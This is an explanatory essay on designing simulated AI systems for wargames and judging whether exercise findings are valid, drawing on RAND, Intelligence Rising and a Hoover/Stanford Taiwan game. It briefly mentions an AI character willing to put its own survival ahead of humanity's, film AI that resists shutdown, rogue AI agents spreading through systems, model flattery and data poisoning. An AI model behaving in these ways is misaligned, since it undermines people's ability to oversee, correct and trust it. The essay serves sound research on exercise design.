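# Realism of simulated AI systems in wargames and the validity of exercise findings

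## Wargames, simulated AI and what makes a finding valid

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions in an invented conflict or crisis and then face the consequences. Governments, armed forces and researchers run wargames to train staff, test plans and study events too rare or dangerous to observe. Many now include an artificial intelligence (AI) system in the scenario. Suppose eight officials are playing the security cabinet of a fictional country, and a neighbour has moved missile units out of barracks. The organiser hands out a half-page report from the country's AI early-warning system, which puts the chance of an attack within six hours at 85 per cent and recommends dispersing the bombers now. One official wants to act at once, but another asks what data the system used. The organiser cannot answer because the system does not exist and a member of staff wrote the report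 the week before.

Officials' reactions to a simulated AI are real, but it is hard to tell what they are reacting to. They may be responding as people in their position would to advice from a machine, but they may equally be responding to a thin briefing paper, or to a game that they suspect is pushing them towards war. An organiser who reports that "officials distrusted the AI" has chosen the first explanation, and something in the design of the exercise has to justify that choice.

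### The parts of an exercise

Wargames need not be about war. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) applies the word to any game grounded in reality in which at least one person has to make decisions, including games about disaster responses and technology problems. PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), an explainer from the Hoover Institution, lists four features: human players, an absorbing scenario, rules that limit the players, and outcomes that depend on their choices. A computer model of combat lacks the first feature, human players. Game designers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in the United States also exclude command post exercises, in which staff work with real equipment.

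A tabletop exercise is a wargame that consists mostly of talk. Participants hear a scenario and say, in role, what they would do, with few rules or none. "Crisis simulation" is a looser name for a game about a political or diplomatic emergency, and despite the name, people make the decisions. In all of these, the organisers move the story along by introducing new events, which practitioners call injects. These are usually written in advance, like the half-page about the bombers. An umpire then decides what follows from the players' moves. This step is called adjudication, and it can be based on rules, dice, human judgement or software. In a game that Hogan and Brennen would call quantitative, the rules list the available moves and fix their effects. In a qualitative one, players may try anything that would be possible in real life, and the umpire works out a plausible result. In the debrief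 at the end, players step out of role and explain what they did and why, and the organisers can ask what they thought of the AI.

### Exercises that train and exercises that produce evidence

A training exercise succeeds if participants leave better prepared. Elizabeth Bartels, a game designer at the research organisation RAND, cites American guidance on military education that calls for wargames with repeated rounds, so that officers deepen their insight. A simulated AI can be far too clever or far too stupid and still serve that purpose, as long as the students practise a useful habit, such as asking where a warning came from.

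An exercise meant to produce evidence has to convince people who did not take part. In practice, exercises mix evidence with persuasion, because a gripping game persuades people whether or not it was a fair test. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. It shocked the players and helped to turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. Senior officials often rely on lessons from games they once played in, according to PolicyEd, and organisations have sometimes changed a game's rules to get a different outcome, or leaked results that suited them.

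Evidence for policy also comes in several kinds. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) summarises a 2020 review in which Bartels described four types of policy game. According to Hogan and Brennen, Bartels's scheme sorts games by whether they aim to understand a problem or address it, and by whether research on the problem is at an early or mature stage.

A *system exploration* game draws out how experts think a problem works and how it may develop. Organisers studying AI might put former missile-warning officers, diplomats and software engineers through one crisis and ask them to trace a false alarm from the machine to the head of government. An *alternative conditions* game varies the circumstances of a decision and compares the results. For example, half the groups might receive a warning from an AI, and the other half the same warning from human analysts.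 In an *innovation* game, players look for options that break with current practice. A team might have to devise a way of checking a machine's recommendation with ten minutes left. In an *evaluation* game, the organisers judge the players against a standard. They might watch whether a team under pressure still follows a written rule to confirm every AI warning through a second sensor.

The same observation matters differently in an exploration game and an alternative conditions game. If six of eight experts in an exploration game predict panic, the count means very little, and the useful result is how they think panic would spread. In an alternative conditions game, the count is the result the game is meant to produce. Sponsors can misjudge this, and War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* warns them that broad questions tend to yield topics for later analysis, while narrower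 ones more often yield specific but still untested hypotheses.

### AI as the subject and AI as the machinery

The AI in the half-page is part of the exercise's subject. The same is true of the AI-enabled vehicles in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020). For that study, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues rewrote the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated combat vehicles, fully autonomous ones, and others with AI-enabled awareness of their surroundings. Organisers also use AI to help run exercises on any subject. Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?* (2025) describes a panel where one speaker wanted AI replicas of real decision makers, another wanted AI to analyse courses of action, and a third used it to write materials for a game that people otherwise ran by hand.

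Hogan and Brennen built Snow Globe, software in which large language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots) can play the participants, moderate the game and answer questions about it afterwards. In one demonstration, a single language model stood in for the whole human group in HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about responding to an AI incident. The software finished a full game in under a minute, compared with twenty minutes or more for people. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) studies AI systems as both players and judges, with no human participants.

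The distinction matters because a poor simulated adviser misrepresents the adviser, while a poor AI umpire can distort every result in the game, including results that have nothing to do with AI. If one model both writes the adviser's recommendation and decides how well it turned out, the advice may look sound only because the same assumptions are built into both roles.

### Three ways for a finding to fail

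In a hypothetical run of the alternative conditions game described above, forty teams face the same missile crisis. Twenty receive a warning from an AI early-warning tool, and twenty receive the same warning from human analysts. On average, the teams warned by the AI tool wait one turn longer before putting their forces on alert. The researchers conclude that officials are slower to act on a machine's warning than on a person's.

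Internal validity concerns whether the AI caused the delay within the game. Perhaps the AI teams also had an extra page to read, or the facilitator, expecting questions, spent five minutes explaining the tool to them. Either would slow a team down regardless of what its members thought of AI. PolicyEd describes the requirement as avoiding bias, meaning that the scenario and rules should not predetermine the outcome. Randomly assigning teams to the two groups and keeping everything else identical rules out most other explanations for the delay.

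A game can pass that test and still lack *construct validity*, which means that what the researchers put in the exercise represents the thing their conclusion is about. The experiment's "AI early-warning tool" was a printed paragraph that gave one figure. The figure never changed, and teams could not ask the tool questions. A working tool might update every few seconds, display the sensor tracks behind its estimate and include a record of past alarms. The experiment may therefore have tested the effect of labelling an unexplained paragraph "AI". The outcome raises the same concern, because a one-turn delay could reflect distrust, or diligence if those teams spent the turn looking for confirmation.

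External validity is whether the result would hold outside the game, with real officials and a real AI system. The players might be students. Even if they are generals, they started using the simulated tool twenty minutes ago, whereas a duty officer may have worked with the real one for years and seen it raise forty false alarms.

Researchers disagree about how much external validity a wargame can have. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2021), count ecological validity, the resemblance between a study's setting and that of the real decision, among the method's strengths. Rautenbach argues that games yield data with more external validity than surveys or interviews do, because players compete and their choices have consequences. RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016), however, maintains that a wargame cannot prove a theory,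 because it involves too many variables for firm conclusions about causes and leaves too many doubts about whether its events apply to reality. These positions are partly compatible, since Rautenbach only compares games with other methods, and games could do better than surveys while still being far from able to forecast real events. Researchers can partly answer RAND's objection about causes by randomising and changing one thing at a time. This does not settle whether a game's events apply to reality, which is especially hard to judge for AI in nuclear command because the systems are classified or do not yet exist, so outsiders cannot compare them with the game.

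### How real the AI has to be

The realism of a simulated AI covers two properties. Technical realism is how closely the simulated AI matches the real or expected system (the reference system) in its abilities, errors, speed and explanations. Perceived realism is how realistic the participants say it is. A simulated AI can have one without the other. For example, a calm synthetic voice that is never wrong may convince officials even if it resembles no existing system. The same officials may find a faithful copy of a real classifier unrealistic because of its missing data and odd mistakes.

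Players fill gaps in a scenario with their own assumptions. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) report in *Wargames as Data* that players of SIGNAL, their game about nuclear escalation, treated the large country at the top of an invented map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, though neither was labelled that way. Players who meet an undescribed AI will probably do the same, imagining one from the news, work or films. *Might wargaming be another instance where “Anything you can do, AI can do better”?* (Ellison and Shepherd, 2025) recommends AI-generated documents, images and video, which can give a scenario an air of authenticity and help hide that it is fictitious. These materials raise perceived realism but not technical realism, so they do not stop players from relying on their own assumptions.

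How much technical realism an exercise needs depends on its question. The half-page about the bombers is good enough for finding out who in the cabinet believes they have the authority to overrule the machine, or whether anybody thinks to ring the allies first. For those questions the AI only has to deliver an urgent recommendation. The same half-page is useless for learning how often officers would catch the tool's mistakes, because it contains no pattern of mistakes to catch. That question needs a series of outputs, some of them wrong in the way the reference system goes wrong, and clues by which an attentive person could tell. (An exercise can present its AI as text, through a human actor or as working software, and the choice follows from the same reasoning.)

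Wargames cannot answer some questions, however good the simulation. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks article by a national security game designer, says that games cannot credibly predict how a new weapon will perform. In the experiment by Tarraf and colleagues, the autonomous vehicles fought according to statistics that the researchers had written into the rules. A game of that kind can show how commanders would use vehicles with those abilities and what would follow, but not whether real vehicles would have them.

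### The trade-off in *Wargames as Data*

More detail also has drawbacks. Reddie and colleagues describe a "wargamer's trilemma" among analytical utility (how well a game isolates and measures the behaviour under study), contextual realism (how faithful it is to the real world) and engaging play (how absorbed the players are). Improving a game on one of these tends to weaken it on another.

Analysis and realism conflict because researchers simplify in order to see causes. If the early-warning tool has a dozen data feeds and a maintenance history, it will be more realistic, but when the AI teams hesitate, nobody will know which feature caused it. If researchers remove too much, the behaviour changes. CyberWar 2025, a game about managing resources in cyberspace, has no map, which makes actions easy to record but may leave players unsure what their actions mean. Realism and engagement conflict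 because realistic tasks can be tedious. A game would be more realistic if the head of government had to choose rations and uniforms for thousands of troops, but few people would finish it. A real warning system must also spend most of its time reporting nothing. Engagement and analysis conflict because each extra option makes play richer but raises the number of games researchers need before a difference is statistically significant, while a game with very few options may not hold players' attention.

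The chapter's examples come from cyber conflict and show the trade-offs designers make. In the International Crisis War Game, expert players form a national security cabinet for three hours and respond to a crisis between fictional countries, while the researchers vary details of the scenario and record what the teams do with nuclear weapons. The adversary follows a script, and a team's choice in the first round does not alter the second. This makes games easy to compare, but players lose the sense of facing an opponent. Island Intercept sets the United States against China over Taiwan, with cards for cyber capabilities and an umpire who rolls dice. Players can win or lose, and they care more, but they may act out a caricature of Washington or Beijing. Jensen and Valeriano gave each of more than 250 participants one of four briefing packets, which varied whether the crisis began with a cyberattack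 and whether the player could respond with one. The packets imitated real National Security Council papers, but these participants also had no live opponent.

Reddie and colleagues call their model a simplification and rightly hedge by describing the three goals as "at least somewhat incompatible". They place games inside the triangle by judgement, without measuring any of the three. Engagement can also support analysis, because bored players choose carelessly, as the chapter itself says, and careless choices are bad data. The three goals rise together up to some threshold, and the trade-off begins only beyond it. For a simulated AI, this suggests that the first few facts, such as what the tool monitors and how often it has been wrong, help with all three goals and have almost no drawback, while a twelfth data feed may advance one goal at the expense of another.

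### Wargames as thought experiments

Ellison and Shepherd regard a wargame as an immersive thought experiment. Players draw on their experience, their factual and theoretical knowledge and their rules of thumb to build a working model of the situation, then use it to choose moves that should bring them closer to their objectives. These decisions are the wargame's output, and their validity depends on whether they faithfully reflect the model the player was using. Neither success nor consistency tests this, since a good decision can fail on a roll of the dice, different players have different models, and a player's model can change over time.

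This definition is narrower than Hogan and Brennen's. It requires opponents with incompatible aims, as well as rules that players know before they decide. The reasoning is that people think hardest when they can lose and can see how. Many tabletop exercises about AI lack both features. Ellison and Shepherd also concede a serious difficulty with their own test, which is that two players can reach the same decision from quite different mental models, so observers can learn little about the players' thinking from the decision alone. For example, one official might disperse the bombers because she believes the AI system, while her colleague does so because he thinks the system is worthless and the neighbouring country is dangerous anyway. Ellison and Shepherd therefore propose collecting far more than the moves, including recordings of discussions, and they see this as a promising use of AI.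 They argue that when the purpose of a wargame is to assess and improve human decisions, AI can only play a supporting role.

Their warning about thin scenarios applies directly to simulated AI. When a game is incomplete, players "fill in the gaps", and the game they end up playing may differ from the one its designers intended. If one official reads the half-page description and imagines a chatbot, while another imagines a network of infrared satellites, each decides sincerely and from a coherent idea of the system, but the organisers will report what were really two exercises as one.

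The two accounts support different claims. If the exercise is a source of data, as it is for Reddie and colleagues, the organisers can say that teams with an AI warning waited longer than teams with a human one, and by how much, provided they ran enough games and changed nothing else. To apply the result to a real command post, they also need other methods, and the chapter recommends pairing games that lean towards analysis with evidence from real events. If the exercise is a thought experiment, eight officials and a single afternoon may be enough to report how those officials reason about a machine's warning, including what they ask of it, what would change their minds, and which of them assume that somebody else has checked. A percentage drawn from those eight would be worthless. PolicyEd similarly holds that wargames in general explain how and why an outcome came about but do not predict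 outcomes. On either account, the organisers have to find out what the players took the AI to be, which they cannot learn from the record of moves alone.

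## Choosing how the AI appears in the exercise

Players' understanding of the AI depends partly on how much of it the organisers show them. In some exercises the AI is only part of the fictional scenario, and nobody in the room interacts with it. In others, players type questions to a working language model and read its answers. The table lists six forms, ordered from the least fully implemented to the most. Many exercises combine them.

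| Form | What players can do with it | What the designer controls | Cost | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background assumption | Discuss its consequences, but not consult it | Where AI is in use and how well it works | A few pages of text, plus the participants' time | What would follow if states or firms used AI in this way? |
| Written description | Read its output, argue about it, act on it or not | Every word, including stated accuracy and failures | Some days of writing; easy to repeat | How do people respond to a given warning or failure, and what else do they ask to know? |
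| Technology track or other rules | Invest in it, deploy it, exploit its weaknesses | The order and speed of advances, the odds, the weaknesses | Months of design and trial games; skilled facilitators | How do people compete, bargain or fight if AI behaves as the rules say? |
| Person playing the machine | Question it, bargain with it, try to mislead it | The role, the permitted answers and the timing, if the person keeps to them | Trained staff at every session; little software | What do people ask a machine that answers back? |
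| Prototype with scripted outputs | Operate it, open its data, check its sources | Every output, error and delay | Software development, and a plot that stays on script | Do users notice errors, look for evidence or read explanations? |
| Live model | Ask anything | The model, its instructions and its information, but not its exact words | Little to set up; much more to test | How do people work with this model, set up in this way? |

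### Assumptions and written descriptions

A whole day of policy discussion can depend on a background assumption. *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) is an exercise about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders to nuclear forces. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran it in Washington on 10 April 2025 with more than 60 senior officials, technical experts and people from civil society. The Pentagon's director for NC3 and staff from Anthropic and OpenAI took part, according to the institute's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025).

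Groups discussed four hypothetical worlds that differ in how far states have built AI into NC3 and what rules govern it. In the AI Stability Zone, AI is deeply embedded, but most nuclear-armed states have signed a declaration on its use and only people can order a launch. In the AI Arms Race, states have embedded AI without agreed controls, and software updates nuclear target lists in real time. Human Controlled Stability confines AI to support work such as logistics and maintenance. In Asymmetric Instability, the United States and China hold back while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea press ahead with fragile systems. For each world, participants considered three functions: strategic warning, adaptive targeting (revising target lists as events unfold) and decision support for commanders.

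Because the organisers assigned each world its level of AI integration, participants could go straight to discussing the consequences. They might conclude, for instance, that real-time targeting would leave leaders no time to consult allies. That conclusion assumes states have built such a system, and the discussion does not test whether they could. In the Stability Zone, states check one another's compliance with the help of zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. To find out whether the method would work across secret nuclear networks, somebody would have to design a verification system based on it, build it and try to cheat it.

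The handout for *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* asks participants not to "fight the scenario" and to suspend disbelief within reason. Without that request, sixty specialists could easily spend the day disputing the premises. But an engineer's objection that the machine could not work is also among the most useful contributions they can make. The handout leaves some room for such objections by having groups list the eight to ten decisions or events that would have to happen by 2030 for their world to emerge, and say which uses of AI are missing from it. An organiser can report those answers as informed opinion about feasibility.

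The worlds are hard to compare because the quality of the AI varies along with the rules. AI reduces false alarms in the Stability Zone but has caused them in Asymmetric Instability. A group that prefers the Stability Zone may like its international norms or just its better AI. This ambiguity matters little in a discussion meant to raise questions, but it would invalidate an alternative conditions game.

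A written description sets out how the AI behaves in a particular crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, in which players act as senior national security officials advising the US president. The players first learn that a cyberattack of unknown origin on autonomous vehicles, drones and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in game time, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are spreading through the world's digital systems. The exercise takes two hours, suits ten to sixteen players and requires no preparation by them, so RAND can repeat it with many groups.

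In RAND's scenario, the rogue AI never communicates and its motives are unknown. Players had to guess at its goals, and said they needed to understand such an agent's psychology better to communicate with it. Their responses are useful evidence about what officials would want to know, but the exercise does not show that a real rogue system would stay silent, because RAND scripted its AI's silence.

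Descriptions also tend to grow during play. In the RAND exercise, an expert briefed the players and took their questions, and any answer that went beyond the script added details about the AI that only one group heard. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario between runs. Organisers who want to compare groups should write down these answers and give every later group the same ones. If they do this, a description suits experiments well, because the designer can change one sentence and leave the rest alone. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), for example, researchers randomly varied the stated accuracy of an AI weapon and later told every team that it had misfired.

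### Rules and technology tracks

Rules let players improvise tactics instead of only reacting to the AI, which is a good reason to choose a rules-based game. Tarraf and colleagues wrote rules that made robotic combat vehicles vulnerable to countermeasures such as jamming, and the remotely operated ones proved easy for an enemy to exploit. Players often used robotic vehicles openly as bait.

Wargames give weaker evidence about how machines perform than about how players behave. In the wargame behind RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players changed the autonomy settings of their systems to signal resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The players themselves thought of using the settings as signals. The escalation depended partly on how fast the game let machines act and what it let them do without permission, so readers need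 to see those rules before applying the finding elsewhere.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a game about AI development in which players run governments and technology companies racing to build very advanced systems. It grew out of free-form role play that began in 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) reported more than 30 events, most of them free-form, with between 3 and 70 participants. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. The facilitator determined the results, sometimes with a random number generator, so the story depended heavily on the facilitator's beliefs about AI and politics.

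The four teams in the structured 2019 game were the Chinese and US governments, Tencent and Alphabet. In each turn, the teams negotiate and then commit to their actions without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator resolves all the actions together. A team can take two policy actions of any kind it can describe, and it also allocates its AI research effort. It can keep either decision secret. Research follows a technology tree, a chart on which earlier advances unlock later ones. In the first version, a team rolled one die for each unit of research talent it had assigned to a project. The game also tracks each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power, which help determine whether a policy action succeeds.

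Avin and colleagues found that the number of research options could overwhelm players, who then chose at random, took the first adequate target or fixed on one distant technology. The online version, which the designers began testing in April 2020, reduced the research tree to two lanes. One lane represents AI that handles language and models the world. The other represents reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, research leads either to an artificial general intelligence that pursues goals or to a comprehensive set of AI services. Two lanes are much easier to play with, but they fix the routes by which AI can advance, so nobody can use the game to find out which route is most likely.

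*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports what three facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, learned from running 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated, had each of them list insights alone before they sorted the lists together. The facilitators had completed a documentation form for only 17 of the games, so they relied on memory for much of this. Most groups had eight to twelve players, and at least 39 games included someone with expert knowledge.

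The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the analysis, and they acknowledge in the paper that they were "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They also exchanged lessons between games, so their accounts are not independent. The designers had built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. In most games, companies did advance faster than governments could regulate them, but this result only illustrates the designers' belief about the world and cannot confirm it.

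Other observations depend more on the players. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Teams' repeated attempts are some evidence of how people reason in a race, even if the cyber-power score gave them the idea, but how often the thefts succeeded depended more on the rules and the facilitator. Someone championed AI safety in almost every game, but the facilitators concede that this may reflect the players' own leanings, since they recruited groups by word of mouth, largely among people already interested in AI risk.

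The paper's section on the game's limits as an AI wargame is mostly about missing actors. The game follows large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, although according to the paper small start-ups were producing the most innovative AI by 2024. Start-ups enter the game only as sudden shocks. The designers had not foreseen the growing role of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and they struggled to represent developers of open models even when they had anticipated them. A full-scale wargame could include more actors, but it would need far more resources and might struggle to keep up with events. The paper favours narrower games about specific risks.

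Using only four teams is partly defensible, because a few companies and states hold most of the power over AI and adding actors might change little. This argument is more convincing for the pace of research than for international agreements. Four teams in one room can reach a deal much more easily than dozens of governments and firms, so a game this small probably makes agreement look too easy.

The designers made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, partly to make players take rapid change seriously and partly to keep the political setting familiar. By 2024 they thought the accelerated pace had been surprisingly accurate. A good match on speed does not show that the other rules, such as those on theft or regulation, are realistic. The game has also changed since. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Cambridge centre where much of the work took place, lists five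 versions for different audiences, so anyone who cites a result should say which version produced it.

### How facilitators rule on what the AI does

In Intelligence Rising, policy actions make up most of the decisions, and no rulebook could cover them all. If a government team tries to nationalise an AI company, the facilitator has to decide on the spot whether it works. They also decide how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports that facilitators differed on both rulings.

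Suppose a company team reaches the top of the technology tree after assigning a quarter of its researchers to safety work. A facilitator who thinks safety is a very hard problem might announce a catastrophe, while a more optimistic one might announce a success after the same moves. Over fifty such games, the proportion of catastrophes would mostly reflect what the facilitators already believed, even if they ruled honestly.

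A facilitator can leave open whether the AI is safe. One of the early free-form games ended with news that general AI existed and that sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. That left the players about as uncertain as real leaders might be, which is fine for an exercise about decisions under uncertainty. Another option is to roll dice for the AI's values. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in an exercise based on *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid progress. The roll produced a character willing to put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. The designer's beliefs still affect the game, because somebody has to set the odds, but the odds are the same for every group and a critic can rerun the game with different ones.

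When rulings depend on judgement, organisers can make them visible. They can write the rule for safety before play starts, record each ruling with its reason, and later give the same moves to a second umpire who does not know the original result. If the two umpires often disagree, the outcome of the game is not a finding. Larger exercises appoint a "white cell", one or more people who only adjudicate. Organisers can also use the debrief, as Avin and colleagues did when they revealed any hidden facts and asked participants to record disagreements with how the facilitator had resolved their actions.

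### When a person plays the machine

A person can play the AI without any software and answer questions that the designers never thought of, but the players are then reacting to a person. Suppose a staff member sits behind a screen and plays the early-warning tool from the missile crisis. An official asks whether the neighbour's movements could be a drill. The staff member hesitates, and the officials take the pause for doubt. The staff member also knows that nobody starts a war during their own state funeral, and lowers the estimate, although the real tool has no data on funerals. When asked for reasons, the staff member gives a fluent account of motives and troop movements, where the real tool would display a number and a list of sensors. If the officials end up trusting this machine, they may be trusting the staff member's good judgement and clear English.

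When a person plays the AI, other players may not know what that person represents. In *The Endgame*, a game for about 40 people, three participants played "the AI". A game designer who took part reports in *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* that some players could not tell whether the three represented an independent superintelligence or criminals misusing powerful models, two threats that call for different responses.

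A fixed response table is the best way to simulate an AI tool with limited functions. The designers list the questions that the reference system could handle and write one answer for each, in the system's own format. For "probability of attack", the operator sends the figure for that turn. For "reasons", the operator sends only the sensor list. Any question outside the table gets the same message, such as "no data". The designers also decide in advance which answers will be wrong, so that the operator cannot correct them during the exercise.

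If every answer arrives as text after exactly ten seconds, its timing no longer shows whether the operator found the question difficult. The operator should sit in another room, since a face reveals as much as a pause. Afterwards, the organisers should compare the log with the table and count how often the operator departed from it. Using a table can make the machine look stupid, because it keeps replying "no data". This is acceptable if the reference system is a narrow classifier, but if it is a conversational assistant, the table removes the behaviour that players are supposed to encounter.

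A human playing the AI can also be too weak. Adler remarks that his plans in the role were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be. Breaking Defense's *Simulating A Super Brain* (2019) reports on a US Army War College workshop where two dozen officers and civilian experts looked for ways for people to imitate a superior military AI. The AI-enabled side could have more time for each move, or more players to think of options. An umpire could show that side the current positions of all pieces and show its opponent the positions from a turn earlier. The opponent's orders could also take a turn or two to reach its units, while the AI-enabled side moved at once.

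These handicaps reproduce supposed effects of AI but not its reasoning. They suit questions about the side facing the AI, such as how a commander copes with a faster enemy. They cannot show that AI confers an advantage, because the umpire has already given the AI-enabled side one. The workshop's participants hoped that a game would persuade Army leaders to support a larger AI programme, and leaders who watched the AI-enabled side win would have needed to know about the handicaps. Extra players also imitate machine speed poorly, since five people may take longer to agree than one person takes to decide.

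### Prototypes and live models

A scripted prototype puts the response table into software. Players see a screen with a map, an estimate and perhaps a button that opens the sensor data, and the designer decides what appears and when. Unlike a printed page, the software can record who opened the data before acting. It can also give each player different information, or delay and corrupt what one of them receives. However, the prototype can respond only to choices the designer has planned for. If the players evacuate the bombers in the first five minutes and it keeps recommending evacuation, they will stop believing that the system is real. Designers therefore have to restrict the choices or write a branch for each.

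Live models remove that restriction, but they also remove most of the designer's control. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic crisis exercise in which an off-the-shelf model played the opponent of NATO defence attachés, and Hogan and Brennen needed only a consumer graphics card for their simulated exercise. The harder part is finding out how a model will behave. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected their AI players to escalate a border crisis, but at first the two sides avoided war.

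### Choosing the simplest adequate form

Adding game mechanics does not always improve an exercise. War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, warns that a game's rules can become the focus and displace learning. Designers can work down the table as follows.

1. Write the sentence that the exercise is supposed to support, and mark the part that concerns the AI. In "officers miss more false alarms when the tool explains itself", that part is the false alarms and the explanations. In "ministers disagree about who may overrule the tool", it is only the existence of a recommendation.

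2. List what players must be able to do for the behaviour to occur. Officers who are to catch a false alarm, for instance, need something to check it against.

3. Start with the background assumption and move down the table, stopping at the first form that contains the marked feature and allows those actions. The ministers' question stops at a written description. The officers' question goes on to a scripted prototype, or to a person with a response table if there is no money for software.

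4. Find out who would supply the feature during play. If a facilitator would have to invent it, write a rule for it or drop the claim that depends on it.

5. Try the exercise on a few people who have not seen it, and ask them to describe the AI. If they disagree about the marked feature, add the missing fact to the briefing and try again before moving to a more elaborate form.

6. Remove any detail of the AI that neither the sentence nor the players' tasks require, and run the trial once more. If the players can still do everything on the list from step 2, leave the detail out.

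## Setting what the simulated AI can do and how it fails

Someone has to decide what the simulated AI can do and how it fails, whether it is working software or only a sentence in a briefing. Players left to guess about a tool that classifies missile launches, for example, will often wrongly assume that it works like the AI in films, which is brilliant and has its own plans, or like a consumer chatbot, which answers any question politely and sometimes invents the answer.

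### Nine lines to fill in

A specification is a short document that fixes the AI's properties before play. It needs at least nine lines: task, inputs, accuracy, kinds of error, speed, stated confidence, explanations, behaviour under attack, and who can switch the system off. The early-warning tool behind the half-page about the bombers can illustrate what players may do when a line is left blank.

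Estimating the chance of an attack and recommending a response are different tasks, and a tool built for one may be useless at the other. If the designer does not specify the *task*, an official used to chatbots may ask the tool to draft a message to the neighbouring country's president, while a colleague who knows AI from films may assume that it already controls the missiles. *Inputs* are the data the system receives and how old they are. Someone used to chatbots may assume that the tool has read this morning's newspapers, and so not mention that the neighbouring country is holding a state funeral.

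*Accuracy* is how often the system is right, and on which test. *Kinds of error* include whether its mistakes are random or more common in certain conditions, such as snow. A player who pictures the film machine expects no mistakes until it turns on its makers. A player who pictures the chatbot expects it to make things up, and will check whether the missile units exist, although this tool is more likely to mistake a drill for a mobilisation. *Speed* affects how players interpret the system's estimates. If the tool needs forty minutes to process a satellite image and players assume it needs seconds, they will read an unchanged estimate as confirmation.

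*Stated confidence* is the figure or tone that accompanies an output. A figure of 85 per cent means little to players unless they know how often an attack followed when the tool displayed that figure before. *Explanations* can be a list of sensors, a paragraph of reasons or nothing. People who use chatbots expect to be able to ask "why?" and may take silence for a fault. If the reference system is a language model, its answers may also depend on how people ask. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in April 2026 that a user's phrasing affects how much a model flatters them. The designer then has to decide how the simulated AI responds when an official types a leading question such as "this is only a drill, isn't it?"

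For *behaviour under attack*, films show a hacker taking over the machine in thirty seconds, and most chatbot users have never had to think about attacks. Work by AISI with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in 2025 suggested that data poisoning, planting harmful examples in the data a model learns from, may be easier than people had believed. The last line is *who can switch it off*, how long that takes and what they lose by doing it. In films the machine resists, and chatbot users just close the window, but cabinet members who switch off their only quick source of warning during a crisis have to wait for human analysts.

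The assumption that a military AI is a chatbot is sometimes right. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) reports that the top American general in South Korea told journalists he regularly consulted ChatGPT to help with command decisions. If the simulated AI is modeled on a chatbot, the briefing should include that fact.

### The Hoover and Stanford wargame

Researchers at Stanford University and its Hoover Institution ran the US-China wargame in *Human vs. Machine*, and readers can check its published briefing against the nine lines. Players act as deputies on the US National Security Council in the summer of 2026. Washington has announced new missiles for Taiwan, Chinese forces have rehearsed what looks like an invasion, and an American carrier group has sailed towards the Taiwan Strait. Chinese maritime militia boats crowd the American ships. Militia members fire on a helicopter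 flying to a destroyer that has a mechanical fault, but hurt nobody. The crews have too much to do, and the existing defences cannot respond fast enough.

The carrier group's commander asks for permission to use a new AI system that links all the ships' defences, ranks targets and tells friend from foe. It has passed its tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis. It can fire on its own, which improves combat effectiveness by 25 to 30 per cent, or leave the final decision to a person. The president wants advice and has set three priorities, in order: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis.

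The researchers randomly varied what teams read about the system's accuracy and its crew's training. Some teams read that the system had assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time in tests, and others read 95 to 99 per cent. Some read that the crew had mostly computer-based training, and others that the crew was well trained. Those in the well-trained group also read that the system had undergone safety evaluation under high stress, in conditions much like the current ones. A difference between the two training groups could therefore come from the crew's training or from the system's safety evaluation.

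In the first move, each team could pick any combination of seven orders, from "hold fire at all costs" to letting the AI choose targets and fire. In the second move, every team learned that the president had put the system on fully automatic, whatever the team had advised. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer in the network had fired on militia vessels and killed Chinese fishermen. China then moved to take control of Taiwan's sea and airspace in half of the treatment combinations, and protested but called for calm in the other half. Teams chose among fourteen responses, including diplomacy, cyber operations and invasion.

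The researchers scripted the misfire, so the game provides no evidence about how often such weapons fail. The briefing describes the system's task and accuracy, but only partly describes its speed. It doesn't specify what data the system uses, whether it tends to miss attackers or to shoot at bystanders, whether it displays its confidence or reasons, or what an enemy could do to it. Players know that a person can make the final decision to fire, but not whether anyone aboard can stop the system once it has started.

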